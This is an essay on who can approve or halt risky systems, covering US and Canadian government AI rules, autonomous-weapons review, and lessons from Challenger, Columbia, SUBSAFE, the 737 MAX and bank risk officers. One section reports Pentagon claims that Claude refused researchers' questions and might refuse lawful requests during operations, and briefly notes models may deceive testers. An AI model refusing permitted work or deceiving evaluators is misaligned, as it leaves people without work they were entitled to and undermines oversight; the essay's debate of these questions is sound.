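Government agencies use AI to screen job applicants, detect benefit fraud and help read medical scans, among other things. Objections to safety requirements usually come from a programme office, the part of an agency that runs a service and wants the system. The official designated to approve or stop the system works in the same government. This official can stop it without a lawsuit, because an agency can order its own staff to switch it off. But the official may share a boss, a budget and a deadline with the people they have to refuse, as a company's safety staff do.

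### The American rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued the main US rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo still applied in August 2026, when the government's personnel office based new hiring guidance on it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It applies to nearly every federal agency, but it excludes AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its safety practices.

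Those practices apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including controlling traffic, diagnosing patients and hiring federal staff.

Suppose a benefits office wants a model to pick out fraudulent claims. Fraud detection is on the list, so the office must treat the model as high-impact unless an official determines in writing that it does not meet the definition. The written determination goes to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse it at any time. The model can still be high-impact even if a person checks its output.

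The agency must then do seven things:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for errors and harm
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer people affected by its decisions a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public comment on it

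A dispute over safety would probably surface in the impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and notes any concerns, and an official then signs to accept the risk. The reviewer can only advise, so if they wrote that a fraud model wrongly flagged too many disabled claimants, the official would have to see the comment but could still sign.

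An agency must safely stop any high-impact use of AI that does not meet the minimum practices, unless the chief AI officer allows an exception. The officer can certify a pilot of limited scale and duration, which then has to follow the practices only where practicable. The officer can also waive one or more practices for a specific system after determining in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations.

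The chief AI officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers. She must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, with her reasons and evidence, but she does not need OMB's approval. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whom the model wrongly flagged could not sue to enforce it.

### Waivers and relabelling

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required them to publish a summary of each waiver by the same date. Even an agency that kept a system secret had to publish how many of its uses had waivers and how many practices it had waived for each use.

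No government-wide total of waivers is publicly known, but the number appears to be tiny. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies did not mention waivers, and that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies using one. Its waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver.

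The small number of waivers might mean that agencies complied, but they also had an easier option than seeking a waiver. To get a waiver, a programme office has to convince the chief AI officer that a safeguard would do harm or obstruct critical work. If the office can show that the AI is not a principal basis for any decision, the requirements no longer apply. The Energy Department relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

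Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, the lists of AI uses that agencies must publish. It also found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these downgrades were probably right, since an office assistant that drafts emails rarely affects anyone's rights, but others are harder to judge.

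Agencies also differ in how they apply the "high impact" label. The health department gave it to two of its nearly 450 AI uses, while Veterans Affairs gave it to 59% of its uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The health department had dropped the label from a system that analyses data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. FedScoop could not tell whether the department had misclassified anything, and the department did not answer its questions.

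The personnel office's August memo gives a more precise test for hiring. If an official independently examines an applicant's records before adopting an AI summary, the AI is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If the official approves the summary without examining the records, the use is high-impact, as MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains. The distinction is sensible, but an auditor would have difficulty checking whether an official examined the records, because the signature may look the same either way.

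The duty to stop had some effect. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the required risk information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from active use. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days. The department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people from photographs.

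Brookings found that agencies' AI inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. This figure may overstate the problem, because agencies first submitted the inventories in December 2025, before the deadline, and a safeguard may exist even if its field is empty.

An earlier deadline, set under the Biden administration's version of the rules, was also extended for many uses. Agencies had reported 227 uses that affected rights or safety by December 2024, and 206 uses received extensions of up to a year, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). OMB reviewed those extensions, so someone outside the agency examined the reasons, but extensions were still common.

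### Canada's levels of approval

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires higher-level approval for systems that are likely to cause more harm. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government management, issued it in 2019 and has revised it several times, including in 2025. It covers systems that make or help make administrative decisions, such as whether someone receives a benefit, but not national security systems.

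The senior official responsible for the programme must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before the system goes into use. The answers produce an impact score, as a percentage of the maximum, and a separate score for safeguards. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the impact score falls by 15%. The final impact score determines the system's impact level.

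| Level | Score | Likely effects | Who must approve operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | No special approval |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | No special approval |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | The department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant |
| IV | 76% to 100% | Very high, permanent or irreversible | The Treasury Board |

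At Levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision in each case. A system that could cut off someone's income would therefore need approval from a more senior official and be subject to stricter rules on its use.

This arrangement is stronger than the American one for the most dangerous systems, because ministers outside the department have to agree before anyone switches the system on. But the programme's own official fills in the questionnaire. If the fraud model had an impact score of 80%, it would need the Treasury Board's approval. With enough points for safeguards, it would fall to Level III, and the department could approve it alone. That gives the office a reason to add safeguards, but also to exaggerate them. Canada requires outside experts to review systems from Level II upwards and departments to publish their assessments, which should make exaggeration easier to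 catch.

### Autonomous weapons

M-25-21 leaves military systems to other policies, and Vought names the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 as one of them. The version issued in January 2023, which replaced one from 2012, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons twice, but does not ban such weapons. Autonomous weapons are those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

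The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that the weapon has passed realistic tests. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

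The early review lets officials ask for a different design before the military has spent years and perhaps billions of dollars on a weapon, whereas in AI developers' own frameworks the main decision mostly comes near release.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review. Congress has required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so legislators could learn of a waiver that the public never hears about.

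### Who answers for the programme

These rules differ in whether the person who can excuse a system from a safeguard also needs the programme to succeed.

| Decision | Who makes it | Does that person answer for the programme's success? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the risk of a high-impact use (US) | An official the agency chooses | Usually, if the agency follows OMB's advice |
| Waiving a minimum practice (US) | Chief AI officer | Not for that programme alone, but for AI adoption across the agency |
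| Approving a Level III system (Canada) | Deputy head | Yes, as head of the department |
| Approving a Level IV system (Canada) | Treasury Board | Not directly |
| Waiving the review of a weapon (US) | Deputy secretary of defense | Yes, as the department's second most senior official |

OMB deliberately encourages agencies to combine the two roles by letting officials who are accountable for a system's mission outcome accept its risks, at the lowest appropriate level, so that they can act quickly. There is a good argument for this, because the head of the benefits office knows how much money fraud costs and will take the blame if the model fails, while a distant reviewer faces no consequences for delay.

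The weakness is that the agency may judge the head of the office by how much fraud she prevents. She will then notice the money saved, but she may not notice claimants who lose their income by mistake and never appeal. NASA separates technical authority from programme authority partly to avoid this kind of conflict.

The chief AI officer is further from any single programme and cannot delegate waiver decisions, so an office cannot get a waiver from its own manager unless that manager is the chief AI officer. But under the memo, the officer is also a champion of the agency's AI goals and is supposed to promote adoption. An agency can also give the job to its chief information officer, who may already be responsible for the system, and refusing a waiver would then make another part of that person's job harder.

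The conflict can be sharper at the Defense Department. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued the 2023 directive and seven months later launched Replicator, an effort to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. If one of those systems had needed a waiver, the request would have gone to Hicks, who had promised to deliver it. The Treasury Board is further removed from the programmes it oversees than anyone else in the table, although its ministers belong to the same government and may have promised those programmes to voters.

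### Anthropic's limits on military use

In 2026 Anthropic tried to impose its own requirements on the government by refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Its restriction on weapons went further than Directive 3000.09 because it would have applied even to weapons that Pentagon officials had approved.

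In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add a term permitting "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term, and that Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in department work.

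The Pentagon argued that a model that refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths. As evidence, it said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it in violation of the First and Fifth Amendments, and that Congress had never meant these powers to be used against a supplier that openly enforced its contract.

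Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one law because that law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Anthropic's good-faith limits did not fit that description. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other, a 2018 procurement law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

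The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this was manipulation regardless of motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

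The court considered only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, not whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The exclusion covers only Pentagon work, so other agencies can still use Claude. But most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading of the law could apply to many other suppliers. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that this reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

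Anthropic had some of the distance that the Pentagon's reviewers lack, because it did not have to win a battle or deliver a weapon on time. It kept its limits even though they put a large contract at risk. It also knew better than any general how often Claude made mistakes. But because Anthropic was not fighting, soldiers would suffer most of the harm if Claude wrongly refused a request during an attack. Voters also cannot remove Anthropic's managers. The Pentagon has a strong case that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. It has a weaker case for also excluding Anthropic from its contractors' work, since the Pentagon could have bought another developer's model.

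On 18 November, the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude.

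## What other dangerous industries learned

NASA, the US Navy, aircraft makers and banks have dealt for decades with disputes between people who want to finish a job and people who want to stop it. After an accident or a crisis, several of them changed who has the final say. Their experience is the best available evidence on how a designated authority works in practice, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

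### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal in time to hold back the hot gas. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) and soot had leaked past some of them, so the engineers did not want to launch below that temperature.

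Thiokol had something close to a veto. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was "appalled" by the company's recommendation not to launch but would not launch against the contractor's advice, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Thiokol's managers then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

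Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. NASA officials asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, but he had none. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold O-rings spring back. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had leaked on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only possible cause. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who worked on the joints, says in NPR's *40 years after Challenger* that "it's impossible to prove that it's unsafe".

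NASA had no proof that the launch was safe either. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned, but even if each had carried a 12% chance of disaster, 24 straight successes would still have happened about one time in twenty. The lack of data put the engineers at a disadvantage only because they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The head of safety in the Tuesday dispute would face the same problem if she had to prove her case before running the tests.

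The officials in charge of the launch never heard the argument. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, had restricted launches in July 1985 because of damage to the O-rings, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. His superiors in Houston and Washington didn't know about the restriction or the waivers. On the night of the call, another Marshall manager decided not to tell them about Thiokol's concerns. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

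In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, and that over several years they came to see damaged O-rings as normal. If she is right, better communication might not have been enough, and sending the dispute to a higher level would have helped only if the people there had not also come to accept the damage.

### The Columbia board's independent authority

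The Challenger commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on the programmes they oversaw for funding. In February 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes this history as part of its investigation.

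A piece of insulating foam had struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the crew was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. "NASA inverted this burden of proof," the board wrote. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same problem 17 years earlier.

The board also found that the shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and that 3,233 of them, about three in four, had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace the part, so the number alone does not prove carelessness. But more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review, and a manager with over 3,000 waivers would struggle to notice one that had become dangerous.

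To correct this, the board recommended an independent technical authority that would:

- set the shuttle's technical standards, and be the only body able to waive them
- decide which events counted as anomalies
- analyse hazards across the whole vehicle
- verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed a new authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again, followed by annual reports to Congress, because it expected NASA to become less vigilant as memories of the accident faded.

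The power to decide what counts as an anomaly matters because shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, so nobody had to explain them before the next launch. Giving others control over waivers would also have taken that decision away from the people who wanted to fly. OpenAI's framework leaves the equivalent decision with the chief executive.

### How NASA handles a dissent

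NASA has three technical authorities that sit outside the chain of command that runs its programmes: one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medical matters. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) calls that separation the cornerstone of the agency's structure. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, a training presentation, cites Challenger and Columbia as cases in which schedule pressure had reduced the attention to safety. Before NASA set up the authorities, its first ideas for reorganising itself had fallen "significantly short of the mark", according to a leader of the House Science Committee at a hearing covered in SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

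A technical authority and a programme manager can still disagree, and any employee can object to a decision. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, both sides then help present the disagreement to higher management, which must document its decision, give it to the dissenter and add it to the programme's records. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal level by level up to the Administrator, who runs NASA. NASA updated the procedure in 2020 and renamed it Formal Dissent.

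This would have helped Boisjoly, who stopped arguing because he believed management had the right to decide once it had heard him. But the Administrator is responsible for NASA's schedule and budget as well as its safety, so the separation the Columbia board wanted does not extend to the head of the agency.

NASA tested the arrangement in June 2006, when its chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They did not fight the decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right. Still, he had heard the objection from the people who made it and took public responsibility for rejecting it, which nobody at his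 level did in 1986.

NASA was more cautious in August 2024, when it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing believed it could carry them safely. The empty capsule landed safely, and the astronauts came home the following March. Starliner's safe landing doesn't prove that NASA was too cautious, any more than Discovery's proves that Griffin was right.

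NASA's later investigation of the Starliner flight was much less flattering. According to Scientific American, Jared Isaacman, the current Administrator, said in 2026 that the most troubling failure was "decision-making and leadership". *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* adds that he found mistakes from the programme's beginning to its end, including an initial failure to classify the flight as a serious mishap. He criticised the agency's leadership broadly, so his remarks are weak evidence about the technical authorities in particular. But they suggest that a separate authority cannot by itself fix the problems the Columbia board found.

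### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963, the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors had used ultrasound to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the condition that the tests not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints. Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was in charge of the Navy's technical standards for submarine safety, told Congress in 2003 that at least one joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

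The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the nuclear reactor.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. A technical authority sets the standards and approves any waivers. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule but must follow the standards. A safety and quality office audits the work. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two offices present, and both must agree. Any of the three offices can stop the certification until the problem is resolved. The Navy reviews the submarine again before it begins normal service.

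The people who want to take a submarine to sea have to prove that it is safe. Workers must produce signed records of the materials, welds and tests. Without those records the Navy will not certify the submarine, even if the work was good and no inspector has shown that a weld will fail.

Anthropic's requirement for two signatures is somewhat similar, but the Navy's nuclear reactor programme does more to protect the person who refuses, because its director's long term makes unpopular decisions easier. The director serves for at least eight years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms.

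In the 61 years after the Thresher sank, the Navy did not lose a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea, according to NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, in 1968. The Scorpion was not certified, though Sullivan said the programme would probably not have prevented its loss.

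The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat better than it should, because only three of the 16 earlier losses came after 1945. At the postwar rate of one every six years, the Navy would have expected to lose about seven submarines in the 40 years after the Thresher. If losses were random, the chance of losing no more than one would be about 1%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the Navy also replaced its old diesel submarines, changed its training and improved its designs over the same period. The record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the three offices rather than these other changes.

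SUBSAFE also slipped, and reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that they were beginning to treat standards as goals. The Navy had by then set up the separate safety office. Its annual staff training now covers the Thresher and includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Without the reviews, people might have followed the written rules less and less, even though the rules stayed the same.

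### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on aircraft makers' own employees to do much of its certification work. Boeing chose and paid its representatives, who were supposed to act for the FAA when they approved a design. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best and the FAA has never had enough staff to check every part itself. American flying also became far safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated this work.

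Two crashes of the 737 MAX exposed the weakness. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator in 2012, a delay that Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their job was to refuse their employer on the government's behalf, though those who felt pressure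 did not necessarily give in to it.

The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected to a requirement. One dispute was over how well the MAX's rudder cables could survive debris from a broken engine. A regulator's staff can therefore be overruled on safety just as a company's can, if their managers are too anxious to satisfy the company.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve new representatives individually, and they have a right to contact FAA staff directly. Supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose more about systems such as MCAS.

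Under the act, Boeing still pays the people who approve its designs. An expert review ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made retaliation harder. But the reviewers thought managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. A few weeks earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out four bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about whether the reform of design approval has worked. Major crashes are so rare that nobody may know for many years.

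Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Boeing's experience suggests that it matters who pays those evaluators and whether a product manager can affect their careers.

### Risk officers in the banking crisis

The shuttle and submarine cases each involve a single organisation, so it is hard to know what would have happened under different rules. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2008 hit many banks at once, and their risk officers had very different amounts of power.

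Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and had relevant experience. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to rare but very large losses, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also later had less exposure to such losses and a higher return on assets.

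*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional signs of good governance, such as a more independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results.

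Both results support giving a risk officer independence as well as a title, which matters for the proposal that AI companies appoint one. But neither study randomly assigned risk officers to banks. A cautious bank may hire a strong risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case it would have done well without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's score before its results, so the losses can't have caused the score, but the bank's general caution could have caused both the score and the results.

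A third study makes this explanation more plausible. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) found that banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again a decade later, even if they had changed their chief executive. Something lasting about how these banks did business seems to have mattered, and a new risk officer might not have changed it.

The studies also measured what happened to the banks and their shareholders. In the invented dispute over the $20 million delay, most of the damage would fall on outsiders. A risk officer who prevented that damage could serve the public very well while making the company's results look worse.

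### Toyota's cord

Toyota lets its assembly-line workers stop the line. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, which lights a signal and brings a team leader. The line stops only if they don't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of that section. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and a mistaken one takes up a few seconds of a colleague's time.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking security alarms works similarly, because nobody has to prove that a breach is real before work pauses.

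A right to stop work is of little use if people are afraid to use it or if managers ignore them. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice and that managers at times disregarded calls for a "time out". At Toyota, the team leader has to come when a worker signals a problem.

The cord is also best at catching faults that a worker can see. It did not prevent the accelerator pedal and floor mat problems that led Toyota to recall millions of cars in 2009 and 2010. In 2014 the company agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had misled the public about those problems. An engineer watching a training run could notice a broken filter but miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

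### Do these lessons transfer to AI?

The obvious objection is that these industries knew much better than AI developers do what could go wrong. Thiokol's engineers were worried about a particular seal at a particular temperature, and a Navy inspector can compare a weld with an agreed standard. AI developers often can't predict how a model will fail, and they mostly write their own standards. A technical authority at an AI company might have little to enforce except its own opinions, which the product team could fairly call arbitrary.

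The objection has force, but it overstates how much the older industries knew. The Navy set up SUBSAFE without knowing exactly why the Thresher sank, and it still doesn't know. It then changed its safety criterion 37 times in 11 years before it put the requirements into a manual. Agreed standards existed partly because an authority had the job of writing them. Before the two shuttle crews died, engineers had noticed a problem, but managers expected them to prove it. The same thing can happen just as easily at an AI company.

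The comparison also works better for some AI dangers than for others. Protecting a model's weights and keeping its agents off the internet are fairly similar to keeping water out of a submarine, because an inspector can list the possible openings and check each one. A checklist might catch an error like the faulty network setting behind OpenAI's September breach. No such list exists for the ways a model might deceive its testers. A company could start with a program like SUBSAFE for security and containment, where the standards would be easiest to write, and leave the harder judgements to a different process.

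Even then, the product team can't strictly prove that a model is safe. If a model refuses to write attack code in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce 10,000 failures. More trials without a failure would lower that upper limit, but never to zero. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. Otherwise a safety officer could withhold approval forever or, if she had to prove the model unsafe, might never be able to withhold it.

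Competition is a more serious difference between the Navy and AI companies. The Navy buys its own submarines, so no rival could win business by skipping the inspections. Many of the submarines' designers and senior managers also go on the sea trials, so their own safety depends on the welds. Boeing is the closest comparison to an AI company, because it developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. Its example is one of the least encouraging, and it supports the argument for rules that bind every developer.

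This evidence is also biased. Investigators study disasters, so they find the warnings that managers should have heeded but rarely count the false alarms that would have delayed a safe launch. The Columbia board chose the Navy's programmes as models because they had succeeded. It also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch, and cited a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches, against 14.6% for commercial ones. But the Air Force and commercial companies may have used different rockets and spent very different amounts on them, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the checks.

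These cases are therefore a fairly strong argument against letting whoever is responsible for the schedule waive safety requirements, but a much weaker one for any particular amount of delay. Software teams release new versions far more often than NASA launched shuttles, so their experience with outside approval is a better guide to the downsides of delay.

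## Speed, error and buy-in

Anyone who can block the release of a dangerous AI model can also block a harmless one, so a company deciding how many people should have that power has to consider both mistaken releases and mistaken refusals. It also has to consider how long decisions will take and whether the people who opposed them will carry them out.

### The arithmetic of approval

People sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones, and an organisation's structure affects how those errors combine. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, in which any of several units can approve it alone. A hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees and considers how many members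 should have to agree and how much reviewing is worthwhile.

Suppose three reviewers at an AI company judge each model independently. Each passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If any reviewer can veto a release, all three have to pass the model, so an unsafe model gets through with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The company could instead take a majority vote, or release a model as soon as one reviewer passes it. The last two columns show what would happen to 1,000 models if one in ten were unsafe.

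| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | Unsafe releases per 1,000 models | Safe models blocked per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 0.8% | 72.9% | 0.8 | 243.9 |
| Majority decides | 10.4% | 97.2% | 10.4 | 25.2 |
| One approval is enough | 48.8% | 99.9% | 48.8 | 0.9 |

A single reviewer would release 20% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, and a majority of three does better on both counts. Compared with a majority vote, the veto rule prevents 9.6 unsafe releases but blocks another 218.7 safe models. It is therefore the better rule only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

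That figure depends heavily on how common unsafe models are. If a share q of models is unsafe, the veto rule beats a majority vote when:

cost of an unsafe release ÷ cost of blocking a safe model > 2.53 × (1 − q) ÷ q

The cost ratio would have to exceed 2.5 if half of all models were unsafe, and about 251 if one in a hundred were.

In the Tuesday dispute, the damage to everyone was $5 billion, 250 times the $20 million cost of delay. If one model in ten is unsafe, the public should clearly prefer the veto rule. The company should prefer it only slightly, because it would bear $500 million of the damage, 25 times the cost of delay. If one model in a hundred is unsafe, even the public would do about equally well under either rule. These error rates are invented. To choose its rule this way, a company would first have to estimate how often its own reviewers are wrong.

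The calculation also assumes that each model gets one review. If the product team kept resubmitting an unsafe model unchanged, and the reviewers' errors were independent from one review to the next, a majority would probably approve it within seven attempts. Under the veto rule, the chance of approval within seven attempts would be about 5%. A company can prevent this by requiring a changed model or new evidence before a second review.

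### Reviewers who share their evidence

The veto rule's low error rate depends on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If all three read the same summary, and it leaves out the trials in which the model wrote attack code, they will probably all miss the problem. If they always voted alike, three reviewers would do no better than one under any of the rules, and 20% of unsafe models would get through instead of the 0.8% the company expected.

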